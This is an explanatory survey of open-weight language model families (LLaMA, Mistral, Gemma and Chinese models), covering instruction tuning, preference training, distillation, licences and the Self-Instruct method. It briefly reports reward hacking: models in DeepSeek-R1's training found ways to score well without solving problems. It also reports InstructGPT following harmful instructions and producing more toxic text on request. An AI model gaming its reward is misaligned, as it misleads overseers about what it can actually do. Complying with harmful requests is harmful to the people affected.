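# Open-weight language model families and the instruction data used to align them

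## Base models, instruction tuning and what "alignment" means here

An open-weight language model is a large language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since 2023, Meta, Mistral AI and Google have released the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released many more. Developers who release a model's weights do not always publish its training data and code, and Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers do.

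A base model, which has been through only the first and longest stage of training, continues text and does little else. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on instruction data, which consists of requests paired with good answers. People wrote the early collections by hand. Later, researchers increasingly had language models write them. The best-known methods and datasets of that later period (Self-Instruct, WizardLM, LIMA and Orca) differ mainly in where the requests and answers came from and how strictly they were selected.

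Researchers disagree about what this extra training adds. It may give the model new abilities, make existing ones easier to draw out, or change little beyond the style of its answers. Developers also rely on it to make the model behave safely.

### Base models

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, the software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text. The text comes mostly from the web and can run to trillions of tokens. A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act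 as an assistant.

A question in a text is not always followed by its answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training assistants, gives an example. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since questions in documents often appear in lists. An instruct model, which is a base model trained further to answer requests, replies that the capital is Paris.

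Even so, the base model may well have learned the answer. Lambert also shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. *Self-Instruct* (2023) measured the same problem in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. On a benchmark of written instructions, GPT-3 scored 6.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much an output overlaps with a reference answer. It mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop. The score is a poor guide to what GPT-3 could do, since a base model with 11 billion parameters scored 25.7 on the same test. The testers had set no stopping rule, and a long output overlaps poorly with a short reference answer even when it contains the right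 words.

### The training objective

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y. The prompt contains the user's request, any earlier turns of the conversation, and often a system message with standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant. A chat template turns all this into one sequence of tokens. It puts special markers, which differ between model families, around each message to show whose turn it is, and it ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates tokens until it produces the marker that closes the turn.

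For a response of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the training loss is

L = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. The sum runs over response tokens only. Take a response of three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223. They add up to 2.303, and a third of that is about 0.77. The second token accounts for 60% of the loss, so the optimiser has most to gain there: raising its probability to 0.5 would bring L down to 0.54.

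Pretraining uses the same formula but counts every token. Instruction tuning changes the text and masks the prompt, so the model isn't trained to predict what users type. It also makes smaller updates to the model. According to Lambert, OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a peak learning rate (which sets the size of each parameter update) of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in instruction tuning. Behaviour can still change quickly. In an exercise that accompanies the textbook, a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model starts out rambling and repeating its prompt, but after a few hundred updates it gives concise answers and then stops.

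L scores the model against the particular wording of the reference answer y. It gives no credit for an equally good answer in other words, and it treats any errors in y as part of the target. Minimising L therefore pushes the model towards the habits of whoever wrote y, including their length, tone, layout and accuracy.

Implementations of this loss vary. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of open instruction datasets, sums the loss over response tokens without dividing by n. In multi-turn conversations, some developers compute the loss on every assistant reply and others only on the last. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also includes the instruction tokens and excludes only the template's markers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt tokens and response tokens separate, adjustable weights. The conventional loss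 sets these weights to 0 and 1, which the paper argues may leave a model weak on unfamiliar prompts and prone to overfitting on common response patterns. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still describes masking the prompt as the normal practice.

Updating every parameter of a large model takes so much memory that it would have kept most academic groups out of this work. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the memory needed by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds 16.8 million numbers, two rank-8 matrices hold about 65,500 in total. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three, and its quality matched or exceeded that of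 full fine-tuning in the paper's tests.

### The rest of post-training

Post-training is all training after pretraining. Instruction tuning usually comes first, and the other methods build on it.

Preference training uses judgements of which of two responses is better. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers that the instruction-tuned model generated for the same prompt. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a numerical score. They usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps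 the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, trains directly on pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ with the loss

−log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)] )

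Here p₀ is the model before preference training, and β sets how strongly the method holds the new model to the old one. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. The updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF and was much simpler to run. Unlike instruction tuning, both methods provide evidence about what a bad answer looks like.

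Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program that checks whether the answer is right. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, introduced the name, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reward most clearly. For mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a rule compares it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler helps evaluate the code. A second, smaller requirement is that the model write its reasoning trace, the intermediate steps before the answer, between designated markers. *DeepSeek-R1* avoids learned reward models for these tasks because its researchers had seen models in large-scale training find ways to score well without solving the problem. The method needs no example answer to copy, but it works only where a program can check the result.

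In distillation, a developer trains a student model on text that a teacher model wrote, or on the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information because they also rank the alternatives. Someone who can only query a proprietary model through its public interface gets only text, and distillation from that text is called imitation. When a teacher's text serves as the response y, the training objective is again L. Much instruction tuning is therefore a form of distillation. For example, Lambert describes the roughly one million instruction examples in Tülu 3 as mostly synthetic, from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. More elaborate forms became common in 2026. Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 were each distilled from a set of specialist teachers that their developers had trained, nine in Kimi K3's case.

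A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers, and it has its own biases.

The distinction between base and instruct models has also become less clear. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, reserves "base" for models without any post-training, but notes that some developers end pretraining with a "mid-training" phase on smaller, better, often specialised text. By 2026 that phase had grown. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), leading coding models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next are mid-trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, including records of software agents at work. *FineInstructions* (2026) rewrites web documents as instruction–answer pairs, about three per document, and produces some 300 billion tokens from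 the larger of its two corpora, enough to pretrain a 1.8-billion-parameter model on these pairs alone. Before-and-after comparisons of instruction tuning are easier to interpret in older experiments, because their base models had seen less of this material.

### Task collections and InstructGPT

Instruction tuning grew out of natural language processing (NLP) research, which already had many datasets for tasks such as translation, summarisation and sentiment classification. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 of these datasets and wrote ten templates for each that phrase the task as an instruction. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. To test the tuned model, called FLAN, on one type, they trained it only on the other clusters. The 137-billion-parameter FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model's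 prompt included worked examples.

Tuning in that study used about 246 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192), against 2.49 trillion in pretraining, a ratio of about one to ten thousand. Models trained on the same tasks without the instructions did much worse, so practice at many tasks does not explain the gain. On seven tasks that already took the form of finishing a sentence, FLAN improved on its base model in only three. Tuning helped most where the difficulty lay in recognising the request, which suggests that it helped the model use abilities it already had. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, tuning lowered scores on unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning some forty tasks had used up the small models' capacity.

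Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) had more success at a smaller scale. For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, they invited the research community to write prompts, and 36 contributors from 24 institutions produced 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The resulting model, T0, has 11 billion parameters and a different architecture from GPT-3. It matched or beat GPT-3, a model sixteen times its size, on 9 of 11 datasets from task types it had not been trained on. Training on more prompts per dataset also made T0 less sensitive to the wording of a request. Sanh and colleagues suspected that ordinary pretraining data already contains a good deal of explicit task practice, such as websites of trivia questions and answers.

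*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of the three collections, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, from 88 contributors. Each task has a definition, 57 words long on average, and most have examples of right and wrong outputs. One or two other experts reviewed every submission, typically over four to six rounds. Wang and colleagues found that a greater variety of tasks and a larger model both improved performance on unseen tasks.

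*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained largely on prompts from its customers. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts, of which 11,295 came from the contractors themselves and 1,430 from customers. The demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers', so the whole set, including validation examples, contains little more than 600,000 tokens of response text. The contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, and OpenAI used a further 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

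The best-known result is that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model had gone through all three steps, so the result can't be credited to the demonstrations alone. The contributions are easier to separate when all the models have 175 billion parameters. Plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt did better, the model trained on demonstrations did better still, and the full InstructGPT beat that last model on about 73% of prompts. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3 and 71% with the prompted version, so a good prompt closed part of the gap without any training.

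InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, though its fine-tuning data held very little of either. In one published example, GPT-3 responded to a question about a program by inventing four multiple-choice options, though Ouyang and colleagues add that it answered that question about half the time. GPT-3 again had the ability but was unreliable, and the training made it dependable. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

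Comparisons between the academic collections and OpenAI's data gave opposite results. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, and their contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively, on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Classification and question answering, which are common in the public datasets, made up about 18% of what those customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Wang and colleagues tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on their own collection, Super-NaturalInstructions, and it beat InstructGPT by 9.9 ROUGE-L points on 119 unseen English tasks from that collection. *Self-Instruct* attributes part of the advantage on Super-NaturalInstructions to training data with the same style and format as the test. A claim that one instruction dataset is better than another should therefore specify the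 test.

### Three senses of alignment

Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as work on alignment, and admitted that the term's definition had been "vague and confusing". People have used the word in connection with instruction data ever since. It covers at least three things: following instructions, refusing harmful requests, and having the goals the developers intended. Researchers built instruction datasets to teach models to follow instructions. The same data partly serves to teach refusals, but it does not directly test a model's goals.

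Following instructions means doing what the user asked, within any limits the user set, such as length or format. Win rates and benchmark scores mostly measure this.

Refusing harmful requests can conflict with following instructions. During InstructGPT's training, contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user, and the model learned to follow most instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Instruction data can include refusals, with a harmful request as x and a polite "no" as y, and the loss is computed the same way as for any other pair. How much a dataset improves a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on whether it includes such pairs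 and how well the model generalizes from them to requests the data doesn't cover.

Whether a model has the intended goals depends on why it behaves as it does and what it would do in situations not covered by training or testing. The loss L does not measure this, because it depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed set of responses. Two models with the same probabilities get the same loss, even if their internal processes differ. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar problem with honesty. They could not directly observe what the model "believed", so they measured whether its statements were true. They also wrote that their approach does not directly address the problems specific to systems more capable than people.

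Alignment also depends on whose intentions the model is meant to follow. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they worked from instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to that group's preferences, and left open how a fairer process would choose the group.

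## How the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families emerged

Large language models were available for download before 2023. Meta published OPT in May 2022 with a logbook of its training, and BigScience, a research collaboration, released BLOOM in July. In April 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit group, released Pythia, a suite of models of many sizes built for research on scale.

### LLaMA and Meta's later models

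In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) judged that none of the downloadable models of 2022 was competitive with Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM or DeepMind's Chinchilla. Their models, which Meta announced in February 2023, had 6.7, 13, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters. All the training text was publicly available, and 82% came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

LLaMA departed from earlier practice mainly by training its small models for longer. The compute needed for pretraining grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a fixed compute budget can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla looked for the split that gives the best model for a given budget, and recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model of 10 billion parameters, or 20 per parameter. Touvron and colleagues objected that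 this counts only the compute used in training, when every answer also takes compute and a smaller model needs less. They trained the smallest LLaMA on a trillion tokens, about 150 per parameter, and found it still improving at the end. They trained the largest on 1.4 trillion, or 21 per parameter, very close to DeepMind's recommendation.

The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size, and it ran on a single GPU. The LLaMA models' small size also helped people who wanted to fine-tune them. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest LLaMA's weights take up about 13 gigabytes, compared with 350 for GPT-3.

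Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers for non-commercial use, but the weights soon leaked and anyone could get them. *Hidden Holes* (2024), a paper on the topology of language models, says the leak "caused some outrage". Academic groups began training LLaMA on instruction data, starting with Stanford's Alpaca in March 2023.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and allowed commercial use. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with a base and a chat version. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter model but held it back because it lacked time to test it for harmful behaviour. Every size was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the smallest improved most over its counterpart in the first LLaMA family. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 35.1 to 45.3, while the largest model's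 rose from 63.4 to 68.9. GPT-4 scored 86.4. Pretraining took 184,000 GPU-hours for the smallest model and 1.7 million for the largest, and Touvron and colleagues pointed out that other companies would not have to repeat this work.

Llama 3 followed in April 2024 with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 added a 405-billion-parameter model in July. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), puts the training corpus at about 15 trillion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, over ninety times DeepMind's ratio. The instruct version of the largest model scored 87.3 on MMLU, between GPT-4 at 85.1 and GPT-4o at 89.1. Meta published both the base and instruct models at every size, so outside researchers with the necessary hardware could do all of the post-training themselves on a model of roughly GPT-4's quality.

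In one experiment in the report, Meta added the training problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, to the last stage of pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24% on GSM8K problems it had not seen, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly changed. Meta kept such data out of the released models. Still, a small base model's high score on a mathematics benchmark can reflect a little training on similar problems late in pretraining rather than general mathematical ability.

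Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 in two versions, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, which Mistral had adopted in 2023, so only 17 billion parameters are active for each token. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) records base and instruct checkpoints for both. Scout's weights alone fill about 218 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so people with one or two GPUs had no Llama 4 successor to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The release also damaged Meta's credibility. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted that it had raised some benchmark scores with specialised versions it never released, and the public model did worse.

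In April 2026 Meta stopped publishing weights for its best model. Muse Spark, from its new Superintelligence Labs, ran only in Meta's own products and a private preview for selected users, and The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it the company's first AI model without open weights. Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, presenting open American models as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The larger model followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token, and can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory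 each, which is possible only if each parameter takes up little more than a byte.

### Mistral and mixture-of-experts

The Paris company Mistral AI released its first model in September 2023 under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) reported that the model beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark they tried. They estimated that a Llama 2 model would have to be more than three times Mistral's size to match it on reasoning, comprehension and MMLU, but only 1.9 times its size on tests of factual knowledge. They attributed the lower figure for factual knowledge to Mistral's number of parameters, which limits how many facts it can store.

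These margins depend on how the benchmark is run. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, Mistral 7B beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 69.9 to 69.6 in the 2023 paper. When Mistral repeated the comparison for its next paper, Llama 2 led by 64.0 to 62.5. Google later tested models on MMLU with twelve combinations of prompt format and evaluation method. Mistral 7B's scores had a standard deviation of 6.9 points, compared with 2.1 or less for Google's own models. Mistral 7B was clearly stronger than the Llama 2 of the same size, but it is harder to tell by how much from any one table.

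Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the Mistral 7B base model on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and used no proprietary data. In blind comparisons on a public website, visitors preferred the result to Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 5,020 times to 4,143, or 55% of the time, even though Meta had put its model through several rounds of RLHF. At least for those visitors, a better base model could make up for much simpler post-training.

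Mistral's next model, Mixtral 8x7B, came out in December 2023. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, explain its design. In an ordinary, or "dense", model every token passes through all the parameters. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. Mixtral has eight feed-forward blocks in each layer, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to two of them. For a token represented by the vector x, the output is

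y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x), with G(x) = softmax(Top2(x·W))

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and W is the router's matrix, learned during training. The product x·W gives one score per expert. Top2 keeps the two highest scores, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. If those scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the other six experts are not used. The next layer has its own router, which can select different experts.

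The name Mixtral 8x7B suggests 56 billion parameters, but the total is 47 billion because the experts share everything outside the feed-forward blocks. Each expert has about 176 million parameters per layer, so eight experts across 32 layers have 45 billion, and the shared parts account for the rest. Each token uses two experts per layer, about 11 billion parameters, plus the shared parts, for a total of 13 billion active parameters.

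Computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, but memory depends on the total number, because the next token may need any of the experts. In Mistral's tests, Mixtral did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on most benchmarks with a fifth of the active parameters. It scored 70.6 to Llama 2's 69.9 on MMLU and 28.4 to 13.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but fell behind on TriviaQA and two tests of common sense.

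The word "expert" is misleading, since the experts don't specialize by subject. Jiang and colleagues found that papers on biology and philosophy went to nearly the same mix of experts. The patterns they did see had more to do with syntax. In code, for instance, the router always sent indentation to the same experts in the first and last layers.

Fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model takes less computation than fine-tuning a dense model of the same size, but the whole model still has to be held in memory. Mixture-of-experts models can also be less stable to train, which is why Meta kept Llama 3 dense. Nearly all the largest open-weight models of 2026 still use the design.

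Mistral published Mixtral's base and instruct models under Apache 2.0, then became more selective. In February 2024 it sold Mistral Large only as a service, and that July it released the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research and non-commercial use. Its current flagship, Mistral Large 4, has open weights. Mistral previewed it on 6 October 2026 as a model with a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, trained from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in the company's European data centres. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral released the weights on 29 October, and gives the active count as 52 billion.

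Between those two dates, Mistral continued reinforcement learning for three weeks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete programming tasks through a command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Post-training alone produced that gain, but reinforcement learning is very different from training a model to copy example answers.

### Gemma

Google's Gemma models are small relatives of its proprietary Gemini models. The first two, released in February 2024, are labelled 2B and 7B. The larger one has 8.5 billion parameters, because Gemma uses Gemini's unusually large vocabulary and the "7B" label excludes the embedding parameters. Google trained the smaller model on 3 trillion tokens and the larger on 6 trillion, using methods and data mixtures modelled on Gemini's. *Gemma* (2024) reports an MMLU score of 64.3 for the larger model, a little above Mistral 7B's 62.5.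 Google released a base and a tuned checkpoint at each size, partly, it said, to let researchers study the effects of current instruction-tuning methods.

Gemma 2, later in 2024, had 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. By then longer training was yielding less and less. *Gemma 2* (2024) notes that the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by 1 or 2%. Google wanted its small models to learn more from each token instead, and pretrained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions by distillation from a larger model's token probabilities. The loss at each position was

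−Σₓ P_T(x) log P_S(x)

where P_T and P_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose a sentence continues with "big", and the teacher gives "big" a probability of 0.5 and "large" 0.4. Ordinary training treats "large" as simply wrong, while distillation teaches the student that it was nearly as likely. Google tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter model with 500 billion tokens of text. Trained in the ordinary way, the model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and with a 7-billion-parameter teacher it averaged 67.7.

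A small Gemma 2 base model has therefore learned from a stronger model before instruction tuning begins. The same is true of Gemma 3, which was released in March 2025 in sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters and could also take images as input. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes its 4-billion-parameter instruct model as competitive with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 instruct model, and attributes much of the improvement to a new post-training method.

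Gemma 4 appeared in April 2026. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), published in July, describes five models. Four are dense, with 2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion parameters (the two smallest counts exclude some embedding parameters). The fifth is a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active. All five can write a reasoning trace before answering. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the largest scored 89.2%, compared with 20.8% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Gemma 3 had no reasoning mode, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better base model.

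The report also includes results from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote. In June 2026 the 31-billion-parameter Gemma had a rating of 1451. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, had 1450, and Claude Fable 5, the leading proprietary model, had 1508. On Arena's Elo scale, a gap of 57 points means voters would prefer Claude's answer to Gemma's about 58% of the time. Votes on everyday questions are a weak measure of performance on hard technical work, where a small model is more likely to fall short.

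The largest Gemma 4 model takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a compressed version takes up 19. Google DeepMind offers the models in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The two versions end their output with different special tokens, so fine-tuning examples must use the token that matches the version being trained.

### Open weights, open source and licences

Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires the code and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla has explained that the definition does not require the full datasets because sharing them can be difficult in practice.

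Prominent developers do not meet even that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence the Initiative approves, but that they may still fail its definition of open-source AI. Some research projects do publish their data and code, including OLMo, Pythia and Hugging Face's SmolLM.

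The developers of the three families have disclosed less about their pretraining data over time. The 2023 LLaMA paper listed seven text sources and the share of each. For Llama 3, Meta gave only broad categories: about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. The Gemma 4 report mentions web documents, code, images and audio, but gives no proportions. The lack of detail makes it harder to tell what instruction data adds. When a tuned model shows an ability that its base model seemed to lack, outsiders cannot search the pretraining text for earlier examples of it.

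Licences also vary. The table combines Lambert's survey of the main releases' terms, as of October 2026, with the developers' own statements.

| Models | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer, Qwen | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence notice |
| DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 | MIT | Keep the licence notice |
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Display "Built with Llama"; put "Llama" in the names of derived models; follow a use policy |
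| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | Separate agreement for companies that sell access to the model and pass $20 million in revenue; display "Built with Muse"; follow a use policy |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | Google's own | Follow a use policy; Google may restrict use remotely |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Separate agreement on the same $20 million basis; display the model's name above 100 million users or $20 million a month |
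| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu's own | Security review for companies above $10 billion |

The licence conditions also apply to fine-tuned versions, which contain the original weights in altered form. They have affected which models people use and test. Google's researchers wrote in 2024 that "restrictive licensing" had kept them from running Llama 2, so they copied its scores from Meta's paper. VentureBeat reported that Google could change the Gemma licence at will, and that this drove many companies to Mistral or Qwen until Gemma 4 moved to Apache 2.0. It is uncertain how far developers could enforce such terms. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of them and that people have mostly not followed the branding rules.

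### The three families in late 2026

LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma no longer dominate open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama in downloads from Hugging Face in February 2026, according to UC Today, which cites Mozilla's figures of 942 million for Qwen and 476 million for Llama. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, eight of the ten most-used models in August had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. This ranking counts only requests sent through OpenRouter, so it leaves out people who run models on their own machines.

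The leading Chinese models are very large mixtures of experts. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active; Kimi K2.6 has a trillion, with 32 billion active; and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has 744 billion, with 40 billion active. Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 belong to the same class. Mistral calls its model the best open-weight model for coding, but it led GLM-5.3 by only one point on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and effectively tied with it on a broader coding index. Gemma competes among much smaller models, which fit on one machine and which a university group can afford to fine-tune.

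In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the proprietary frontier. He used the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. He defined each open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

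On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model was Amazon Ergo, which scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Ergo had been released two days before, so Muse Spark Open had held the American lead, which Meta had claimed for it, for less than seven weeks.

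A model's lag grows each day until a better open-weight model replaces it, so lags at release are easier to compare. They were 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 71 for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Meta's largest Llama was closer to the frontier in July 2024 than most of its successors from other companies have been. Raschka adds that proprietary developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

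Other methods give similar results. Mozilla cites the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into its own index and finds an average gap of about four months. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, where length is the time a task takes a person.

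## Self-Instruct and Alpaca: having a model write the training tasks

Super-NaturalInstructions took many contributors to write, and people who write tasks by hand also tend to choose ones that NLP researchers already study. Yizhong Wang, the collection's first author, and six colleagues therefore tried having GPT-3 write the tasks. They published the method in December 2022 as *Self-Instruct*.

### How Self-Instruct works

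Self-Instruct begins with 175 seed tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote. Each has an instruction and one instance, which is an output plus an input if the task needs one. New tasks then go through four steps, and the instructions that pass join a pool that later prompts draw from.

First, GPT-3 writes new instructions. The software picks eight from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The prompt ends with "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continues the list. This suits a base model, which tends to follow one question with several more.

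Second, GPT-3 labels each new instruction by whether it is a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of possible answers. The prompt for this step contains 31 solved examples, of which 12 are classification tasks and 19 are not.

Third, GPT-3 writes instances. For most tasks it writes the input first and then the output, such as a list of numbers followed by the same list sorted. This order produced lopsided data for classification tasks. In grammatical error detection, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences, so nearly every example had the same label. A student model trained on such data could reach a low loss by always giving that label. For classification tasks, GPT-3 therefore writes the possible labels first and then an input to fit each one.

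The last step is filtering. A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has k words and the texts have m and n, the score is

F = 2k / (m + n)

Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about the sea" and GPT-3 generates "Write a short story about the sea". Each has seven words, and six of them match in order, so F = 12/14 = 0.86 and the filter rejects the new instruction. "Compose a few lines of verse on the ocean" has nine words and shares only "a" and "the" with the original, so it scores 4/16 = 0.25 and passes. The filter has rejected a request for a story and accepted a second request for almost the same poem. It limits repeated wording, so it catches repeated tasks only when they are worded similarly.

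Simpler rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process, along with instructions of extreme length and outputs that repeat the input. They also remove instances that have the same input but different outputs.

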